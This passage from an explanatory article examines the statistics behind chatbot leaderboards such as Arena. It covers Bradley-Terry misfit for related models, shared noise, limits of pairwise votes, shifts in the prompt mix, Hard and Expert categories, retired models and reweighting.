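3. Average these differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This is the lead that the shared opponents imply.
4. For each kind of pair, fit a line through the origin that predicts the direct lead from the implied one.

No vote enters both sides of the comparison. If logits add up, the slope of the line is 1.

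Judging by their results against shared opponents, Llama 3 70B should win 60.3% of votes against Llama 3 8B, the smaller version of the same model, which is a lead of 73 Arena points. It won 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, a lead of 105 points. The standard error of that win rate is about half a percentage point, so chance in the direct votes can't explain the difference.

The researchers also fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a multiplier k for each kind of pair:

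ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = k (θ_i − θ_j)

Unrelated pairs have a k of 1. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%.

| Kind of pair | Slope, 2024 log | k, 2024 log | k, 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

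Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.20 to 1.76, because only 17 such pairs had enough votes. The 2025 release contains about a thirteenth as many votes. Its three multipliers clearly differ from 1 when taken together, but each is uncertain on its own.

Related models also tie more often. Voters named no winner in 44% of battles between versions and 43% of battles between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Counting ties as half-wins therefore hides part of the effect and lowers the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

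Differences in the prompts or times at which related and unrelated models were compared probably don't fully explain the effect. Giving every kind of pair the same mix of difficulty, code, language and conversation length left the multipliers at 1.37, 1.25 and 1.13. Giving each model a separate strength for every week changed them just as little. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching at about the same time doesn't produce the effect.

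For the 2025 release, which includes the prompts, the researchers sorted the votes into 20 topics and gave each model a strength for each topic. The multipliers rose to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24, whereas they should have fallen toward 1 if topics had caused the effect. However, the 20 topics are coarse, and prompts within a topic can still differ a great deal.

The effect hardly changes the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. Adding the multipliers and terms for the extra ties gave a ranking with a correlation of 0.9999 to the original. No model moved by more than 8 points, and no two related models swapped places.

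The misfit matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, estimating the win rate from 1,000 decisive votes between the two versions gave a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. When the same number of votes was spread over other opponents and the win rate was calculated from the scores, the error was 3.0 points, and most of it would remain however many votes the lab collected.

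### Shared noise

The earlier derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula gave each answer independent random noise, but answers from two related models may share some of their noise. Both models might misread the same prompt, or write in a style that the voter dislikes. When the voter compares the two answers, the shared noise cancels, just as prompt difficulty does, so the stronger model wins more often than if their noise were independent.

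Suppose the noise in each answer is normally distributed with variance σ², and the noise in two answers has correlation ρ. The noise in their difference then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If the correlation is ρ_0 for unrelated models, the multiplier for related ones is

k = √[(1 − ρ_0) / (1 − ρ)]

A multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of 0.47 if unrelated models share no noise, or 0.63 if unrelated models have a correlation of 0.3. Both values are approximate because the researchers estimated the multipliers with the logistic curve.

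Other human data fit this account. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated several answers to the same prompt side by side. With each model's average subtracted, ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. PRISM contains only two such pairs of versions, so the support is modest.

Arena's votes aren't enough to identify the source of the shared noise. Some voters may like everything a lab makes, or a whole family of models may be good at certain prompts. Either would make related models rise and fall together, even if voters compared similar answers the same way they compare different ones. Separating these causes would require several people to judge the same answers and each person to judge many models.

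*Similar Models, Broken Odds* includes a small crossed experiment in which eight models answered the same 200 prompts and four language models judged the answers. Models from the same family tended to do well and badly on the same prompts. A model's share of wins on a prompt had a correlation of 0.35 with the share of another version of the same model, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models.

The judges also chose the best of three answers. When an answer from a sibling of model A replaced an unrelated one, the remaining competitor's odds against A rose by 0.10 logits, so the sibling took votes mostly from A. The shift fell to 0.03 logits (95% interval −0.03 to 0.09) when the researchers compared choices only within the same prompt. This suggests that differences between prompts account for much of the effect, at least when language models are the judges.

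Xing instead suggests that the multipliers are unequal because voters notice some differences more easily than others. An even split can then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way most voters miss. If near-copies are harder to tell apart, votes between them should be closer to even. Their decisive votes are in fact more lopsided, though their extra ties would fit Xing's explanation better.

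### What pairs of answers cannot reveal

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise votes, however many are collected, cannot reveal how strongly every pair of models is correlated. They study models of choice in which the noise is normally distributed and may be correlated between options in any way. For three or more options, infinitely many combinations of strengths and correlations predict exactly the same pairwise votes.

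In the simplest case, three models, A, A′ and B, are equally strong. Votes between any two of them split 50 to 50, whether A and A′ are independent or nearly identical. The two cases differ when voters pick the best of all three answers. If the models are independent and equally variable, each wins a third of the time, but if A and A′ are nearly identical, B wins about half the time and the other two share the rest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices are enough to identify all the strengths and correlations, apart from an arbitrary origin and scale.

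Pairs aren't enough, roughly because there are more unknowns than win rates. With 53 models there are 1,378 win rates, but 1,429 unknown strengths and correlations, even after the analyst fixes the origin and the scale.

Multipliers have the same problem if every pair can have its own. Xing gives an example in which A is the strongest of three models and C the weakest, but the difference between B and C is by far the easiest to see. A beats B and C by 0.2 logits each, and B beats C by 1 logit. With 100 votes per pair, the expected results are:

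| Model | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| B | 45 | – | 73 | 118 |
| C | 45 | 27 | – | 72 |

When fitted to equal numbers of votes, a Bradley-Terry model ranks chatbots by total wins. It therefore puts B about 19 Arena points ahead of A, even though A beats both B and C. This example requires much larger distortions than those found on Arena. If A is as far ahead of B as B is of C, the multiplier for B against C is five times the one for A against B, whereas the largest estimate for related models is 1.37.

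*Similar Models, Broken Odds* avoids these limits by assuming that all pairs of the same kind share one multiplier, which leaves only three to estimate. The labels come from outside the votes, so the researchers couldn't choose them to fit the results.

### Models with more parameters

Ameli and colleagues tried to learn the correlations from the votes alone. Their model divides the gap between two strengths by a spread that depends on the pair:

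ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = (θ_i − θ_j) / √s_ij

Here s_ij is the variance of the difference between the two models' performances, so when the models share much of their noise, s_ij is small and the votes are lopsided. Estimating every s_ij separately would take too many parameters, so Ameli and colleagues build them from a few numbers per model.

They interpret only the spreads, because many different sets of correlations give the same spreads. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that votes don't generally determine the spreads either, so the estimates depend on the assumption that a few numbers per model are enough.

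Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of the statistical model and found that allowing for these spreads changed the ranking more than the treatment of ties did. The top ranks stayed stable, and most of the changes were among weaker chatbots.

Another way to enlarge the model is to allow cycles. A simple version gives each chatbot two extra numbers, u and v:

ln [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = θ_i − θ_j + u_i v_j − v_i u_j

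With suitable parameter values, three equally strong chatbots can each beat the next 70% of the time, with the third beating the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. A model that allows this can represent a chatbot whose style works well against one particular rival.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* tested versions of Bradley-Terry with spreads and with cycles on held-out votes. Plain Bradley-Terry with ties had a log loss of about 1.05 per vote. Adding either spreads or cycles lowered the loss by at most 0.0002, and made predictions worse for pairs of chatbots left out of the fit. Adding six parameters for family relationships lowered the loss by about 0.001 on the 2024 votes, almost entirely by predicting ties better.

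One score per model is therefore wrong in detail but hard to improve on for predicting votes. When two models are close, even a noticeable error in the odds barely raises log loss. With a gap of half a logit, making the gap 10% larger changes the win rate by only about one percentage point.

### Winning often and being good on average

A perfect fit still wouldn't guarantee that the top model gives the best answers on average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, show this with three imaginary robot controllers, each scored from 0 to 1 on the same tasks:

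| Controller | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on 30% of tasks, otherwise 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 1 on 70% of tasks, otherwise 0 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.8 or 0.9, equally often | 0.85 |

C has the highest average score, but B beats C on the 70% of tasks where B gets a perfect score. How badly B loses on the rest doesn't affect its win rate. If the scores are independent, C also beats A on 70% of tasks. B beats A on 49% of tasks, loses on 9% and ties on 42%.

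With 100 comparisons per pair and ties counted as half-wins, B has 140 wins, C has 100 and A has 60. The Bradley-Terry model puts B 100 points ahead of C, and more data would only increase the statistical confidence in that order.

A test of additivity might not detect this. Without the ties, the odds are 7 to 3 for B against C, 7 to 3 for C against A and 49 to 9 for B against A. Since 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, the first two logits add up exactly to the third. The Bradley-Terry model therefore fits these results exactly, but it ranks the controllers differently from their average scores.

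The same could happen with chatbots. One that gives a brilliant answer 70% of the time and a useless one otherwise would rank above one that is always good. Some users would want that order, but someone who relies on every answer would not. Badithela and colleagues recommend ranking robots by their measured scores, but accept that preferences are more useful for chatbots, where nobody has a precise measure of an answer's quality. Asking arena voters whether each answer is acceptable would at least show how often the inconsistent chatbot fails.

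### Removing the misfit or enlarging the model

When a statistical model fits the votes poorly, statisticians usually add terms to it, because their aim is to explain the votes. If related chatbots behave differently from unrelated ones, for example, the formula should include a term for family relationships. Discarding the votes that don't fit would make the fit look better without describing voters any more accurately.

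Rasch analysts often remove the questions that don't fit instead of adding parameters to the model. They want to build a measuring instrument, and the author of a test can choose its questions. A math question that depends on knowing the rules of cricket favors some pupils for reasons unrelated to math. An extra parameter could describe that advantage, but the comparison between two pupils would then depend on whether the test included cricket. Removing the question keeps the comparison independent of the choice of questions.

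In the study of life events that Andrich describes, the researchers kept only the events that fitted the Rasch model, which let them use students' comparisons of five events to place the other 46 on the students' scale. Andrich also notes that differences between groups may be as informative as agreement, which is a reason to examine misfit before removing it.

Removing prompts would be harder to justify on an arena meant to reflect real use. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 logits on 70% of prompts, while B leads A by 2 logits on the other 30%, which are proofs. B wins about 53% of all votes and ranks 20 points ahead. If the arena removed the proofs because they didn't fit the pattern, A would win 62% and rank 87 points ahead. The new scores might fit the remaining votes much better, but they would no longer reflect the full range of prompts visitors send, and people who need proofs would choose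 the wrong model.

The arena would also struggle to identify individual prompts that don't fit, because most have only one vote. A surprising vote could come from an unusual prompt, an unusual voter or chance. In practice the arena could remove only whole categories of prompts, including many prompts that do fit.

A set of prompts that fit well could still be useful as a separate test, for example to track models over time, provided the arena published those results alongside the ranking from all votes. It wouldn't fix the misfit among related models, whose multipliers stayed above 1 on code and on everything else, and on the hardest and the easiest prompts. To fix that, the arena would have to remove models, keeping perhaps one from each family, and a lab could then no longer use the leaderboard to compare its new version with the old one.

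## Whether the mix of prompts changes the ranking

In that example, the arena changed its leader by removing the proofs. Visitors could have the same effect by asking for fewer of them.

Whether a new mix of prompts changes the ranking depends on how the prompts differ. If difficulty lowers every model's strength equally, it cancels out in votes that pick a winner. Ignoring it then doesn't distort the ranking, even if one model gets harder prompts than another.

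The harm starts when the gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose A leads B by 0.8 logits on hard prompts, which gives it 69% of those votes, and trails by 0.2 logits on easy ones, which gives it 45%. A's marginal score then depends on how many prompts of each kind visitors send:

| Share of hard prompts | A's share of votes | A's lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.4% | −18 |
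| 30% | 52.2% | 15 |
| 50% | 57.0% | 49 |
| 70% | 61.8% | 84 |

The models and the voters' tastes are the same in every row, but B leads whenever fewer than about 21% of prompts are hard. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of prompts and misleads only those who apply it to a different mix, as a company might if its staff ask mostly hard questions.

Models on the site at the same time get roughly the same mix of prompts, because Arena doesn't choose models to suit the prompt. The mix may differ for models from different periods. Suppose 30% of prompts are hard while A is on the site, and 70% are hard later, when an identical copy joins. If both have battled only B, the copy will score nearly 70 points higher than A.

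### How Arena's prompts have changed

Arena's mix of prompts has changed a lot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site, reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

Hard prompts have become more common too. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) reports that they made up about 20% of the total, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports 37% in mid-2025. For the two models in the example, that increase would turn a 1-point deficit into a 27-point lead. But some of the increase comes from a change in the language model that labels the prompts. LMArena's precision and recall figures for the two labelers imply that the new one marks about 1.2 times as many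 prompts as hard, which would turn 20% into 24%. For instruction-following prompts, the new labeler marks only half as many as the old one.

Arena's filter for repeated prompts also affects the mix. Many first-time visitors type a greeting such as "hello", so in 2024 the site capped about 1,000 of the most common prompts at 25 copies each. The cap removed 8.6% of votes, mostly on very easy prompts.

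Some evidence suggests that these changes had little effect on the gaps between models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber*, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat during 2024, with a trend of 0.00 percentage points a month (standard error 0.13). Even at the edge of the 95% interval, the change over the period would be about 2 percentage points, or roughly 13 Arena points for closely matched models. However, this is an average over many pairs, so it would miss shifts that helped the stronger model in some pairs and hurt it in others.

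*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* reports much larger differences between languages. The top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average in rankings restricted to one language family, and Grok-4 came last of 52 on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Small samples probably exaggerate such differences. The researchers compared how widely scores spread in groups with as few as 50 votes, but a ranking of 52 models has 51 scores that can vary freely, so it can fit 50 votes almost perfectly regardless of the voters' preferences.

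They also point out that 72% of decisive votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair. This isn't evidence that voters want different things, because the figure would be the same if everyone had the same tastes and the better model won 64% of the votes in every pair. The 36% it lost would cancel another 36%, making 72%.

Follow-up questions are a clearer case of the mix affecting scores. After a vote, Arena gives the winning answer to the next two models as context. When LMArena included votes from these later rounds, the scores of all Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose. Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model.

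After a tie or a both-bad vote, each new model continues from the previous answer on its own side of the screen. The two models are then responding to different conversations, so prompt difficulty may not cancel out, even if it is purely additive.

### Votes from direct chats

On May 12, 2026, Arena changed the mix of prompts by counting votes from a new source. Since March, it had been turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. It planned to add the votes cast before May 12 over the following month. According to Arena, the new battles include earlier conversation as context and involve longer queries, harder prompts, and more coding and instruction following.

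The votes showed two biases. Users favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same organization as the earlier turns of the chat. Arena added a regression term for each, which in effect gives

logit of P(left beats right) = θ_left − θ_right + α d + β (s_left − s_right)

Here d is 1 for a battle in a direct chat and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 for a model from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The fit estimates α and β from the votes. Without the second term, a lab whose models are popular in direct chats would gain points whenever another of its models continued the conversation.

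With a single β, the estimated advantage is the same for every lab. In the earlier study of follow-up questions, the effect of a model's own family on its performance was clear for Gemini but mixed for OpenAI's models, so the correction is probably too small for some labs and too large for others.

Neither term adjusts for the harder prompts. A model that is relatively good at them gains from the new votes, which is reasonable if the leaderboard is meant to cover everything people ask. But scores from before and after May 2026 are based on different mixes of prompts.

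The new votes also change the scale. Arena discards a direct-chat battle if the user skips the vote, so these battles add no half-wins. In the earlier example, half-wins shrank a 70-point lead to 45. If half of all votes came from direct chats, the lead would be 58 points, a gain of 13 even if the new prompts were exactly like the old ones.

### Hard and Expert prompts

Arena publishes separate rankings for hard prompts. A language model checks each prompt against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Prompts that meet at least six go into the Hard category. A request for ten sentences ending in "apple" meets three, and a request to solve a well-known integral step by step meets six.

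Arena Expert, launched in November 2025, is narrower than Hard. A language model reads each prompt, without the answers, and judges whether it shows the reasoning and knowledge of an expert in its field. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, 5.5% of prompts qualify, compared with about a third for Hard. About seven in ten Expert prompts are also Hard, and the rest tend to be advanced but non-technical.

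Neither label depends on whether models fail. A good model can solve the integral, which is a textbook exercise, so a prompt can be labeled Hard and still have a low difficulty b_q.

LMArena argues that Expert prompts separate models better because the top 30 models' scores span a wider range on them. Small samples can widen the range by chance, so LMArena drew 20 random samples from all prompts and from Hard prompts, each with as many votes as the Expert set. The range averaged 56 points in the samples from all prompts and 66 in those from Hard prompts, compared with 84 for Expert prompts.

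The range of model scores is 1.5 times as wide for Expert prompts as for prompts in general. This is evidence about the prompts' sharpness, not their difficulty, because it concerns the gaps between models.

Besides sharpness, a smaller share of undecided votes would widen the gaps. If undecided votes make up 36% of the total, their share would have to fall to about 4% on Expert prompts to explain the whole difference, which is unlikely. On Hard prompts, a fall to 24% would be enough. A narrow category can also widen the gaps by bringing out models' specialties, which average out over all prompts. A better comparison would include equally narrow categories of ordinary prompts, such as recipes.

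Specialties clearly play a part. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares general and Expert scores for 139 models in December 2025:

| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

Sharpness can't turn Opus's 5-point deficit into a 105-point lead. Even if the deficit were due to chance and Opus were really 5 points ahead, its lead would have to grow by a factor of 21, far more than the factor of 1.5 for the category as a whole. So the share of expert prompts affects which of these two models ranks higher.

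LMArena attributes the wider gaps to the higher standards of experts. But a higher standard applies equally to both answers in a comparison, so it would not widen the gap between them. More consistent voting would widen the gaps, but it would not reverse the order of two models.

In the same analysis, Opus has an "Expert Advantage" of +85 and Grok has one of −25. Each number depends on how Arena anchors the two lists, but the 110-point difference between them doesn't. Models that reason at length before answering had a median advantage 24 points higher than that of other models, so a larger share of expert prompts would tend to move them up the overall ranking.

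### Unequal sampling and retired models

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which covers 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025, found that Arena showed some labs' models far more often than others'. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Several of the paper's authors had themselves entered models from the company Cohere.

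Unequal sampling mainly affects precision. A model with ten times as many votes has a confidence interval about a third as wide, but its score isn't biased if it gets the same mix of prompts as other models. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the site shows the best models more often, whichever lab made them, to improve users' experience.

Retirement is more serious because it limits a model's votes to the period before it was retired. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped sampling 205 models without telling their makers, while its official list of retired models had 47 names. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

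They then simulated 2,000 battles among four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on one kind, and the rest shifted toward the other. When D dropped out halfway, A and D ranked lower, and B and C ranked higher, than when all four models stayed throughout.

The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it uses very large differences between tasks. B beats D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. If D wins the other battles, the gap between them changes by more than 600 Arena points, compared with 110 for Opus and Grok. The ranking with all four models is also an imperfect reference, because it averages over old and new tasks and may not describe performance on the new ones.

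The paper's second concern is that retiring models could break the chain of battles connecting the models. This seems less likely on Arena, which said in August 2025 that it keeps retired models' battles in the calculation, so those models can still link others that never faced each other.

The most heated dispute was about private testing. Before a launch, a lab could test several versions anonymously and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and estimated in a simulation that publishing only the best version could add about 100 points. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of strengths, and that the bias would be around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce about 11 points. Much of the 100-point gain comes from finding a version that is really better, which isn't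 an error in its score.

LMArena promised to mark retired models and to label some scores as provisional, but it didn't respond to the simulation with shifting tasks. Singh, Nan and colleagues repeated that argument in slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Arena has since made several changes:

- In July 2025 it improved the weighting that gives rare pairings more influence.
- In September 2025 it began marking the score of a model tested before its release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.
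- Its April 2026 policy promises a public list of retired models and says that sampling is typically uniform, with more battles for new and leading models.

These changes make the process more transparent, but they don't correct for a changing mix of prompts. The weighting changes how much each pair of models counts but not which prompts the pair answered, so it would leave the gap of nearly 70 points in the example with the identical copies. Arena says its scores are unbiased however it samples, but this is true only if the gaps between models don't vary with the prompts, or if every pair gets the same mix. Sampling new models more often also concentrates their votes in the weeks after launch, so the prompts from those weeks have a large influence on their scores.

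### Categories, fixed weights and shared prompts

An arena can publish a separate ranking for each category, as Arena does, or predict one for each prompt. Readers can then choose the ranking closest to their own use. Category rankings need enough votes in every category. On the Expert list published at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score had a margin of ±12 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, had a margin of ±36.

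The mix of prompts within a category can also change. Expert prompts could shift from mathematics to medicine, for example. A category's definition can change too. In October 2025, Arena narrowed its Coding category to exclude prompts that merely looked like code, and recalculated the older data to match. Without that recalculation, scores from before and after the change would have been based on different kinds of prompt.

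Reweighting keeps a single ranking but fixes the mix. The analyst chooses a target share for each category and gives each vote the weight

target share / actual share

Suppose the target mix is half hard prompts and half easy ones. In a month with 30% hard prompts, each vote on a hard prompt gets a weight of 1.67 and each vote on an easy one gets 0.71. In a month with 70% hard prompts, the weights are swapped. Model A from the opening example then leads B by 49 points in both months, instead of 15 in one and 84 in the other.

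LMArena reweighted its eight largest occupational categories to count equally, because software prompts made up about 28% of the total and writing about 25%. In the reweighted ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1445. LMArena left out smaller categories because large weights on a few votes would have made the scores too noisy. If LMArena made Expert prompts count for half the total instead of 5.5%, the confidence intervals would be about 2.2 times as wide.

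Reweighting also needs stable labels, some votes from every model in every category, and gaps between models that stay the same within each category. If a model was retired before visitors began asking a new kind of question, reweighting can't supply the missing votes. Someone also has to choose the target mix, and that choice partly determines which model wins. Weighting eight occupations equally is no more neutral than using the mix that visitors happen to send.

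Giving every model the same prompts avoids the problem of a changing mix. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, does this with 70 prompts and a fixed set of 20 comparison models, called anchors. A language model acts as judge and compares each new model's translations with those of every anchor, which takes 1,400 judgments and costs about $6.59. Adding other models later doesn't change a model's score. Scores are comparable only while the anchors, the judge, its instructions and settings, and the scoring software stay the same.

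Human voters could supply 1,400 judgments per model, since Arena already requires at least 1,000 votes, though they would have to judge stored questions instead of their own. Some questions recur naturally. In traffic to Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. But frequently repeated prompts include many greetings, so they would be a poor sample of what people need.

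Labs can also prepare for a fixed set. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on data that was 70% from Arena. Its win rate against a rival model on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that a language model had judged the answers and that the result doesn't apply to its live site. That is a fair defense of the live ranking, but labs could still train for a fixed set.

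### Scores from different years

These remedies can keep the prompts the same, but their scores still measure models only relative to one another, so the scores can't be compared in absolute terms across years.

LMArena keeps Mixtral's score fixed, which stops the whole list from drifting up or down, but a change in the mix of prompts can still move every other model's score. If visitors switch to prompts that widen all score gaps by 10%, a model 300 points ahead of Mixtral gains 30 points without improving. If the new prompts suit Mixtral better, the other models' scores fall.

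Relative and absolute measures diverged over Arena's first 16 months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* estimates that an average model from August 2024 would beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, a lead of roughly 220 points. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles at the start and 20.6% at the end. Stricter voters or harder prompts could have offset the improvement, and the scores alone can't show how much better the answers had become.

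A fixed set of anchors comes closer to a lasting scale, but the scores are still relative. A high score on *JP-TL-Bench* means that a model's translations usually beat those of 20 older models. A publisher can't tell from that score whether the translations are good enough to print.
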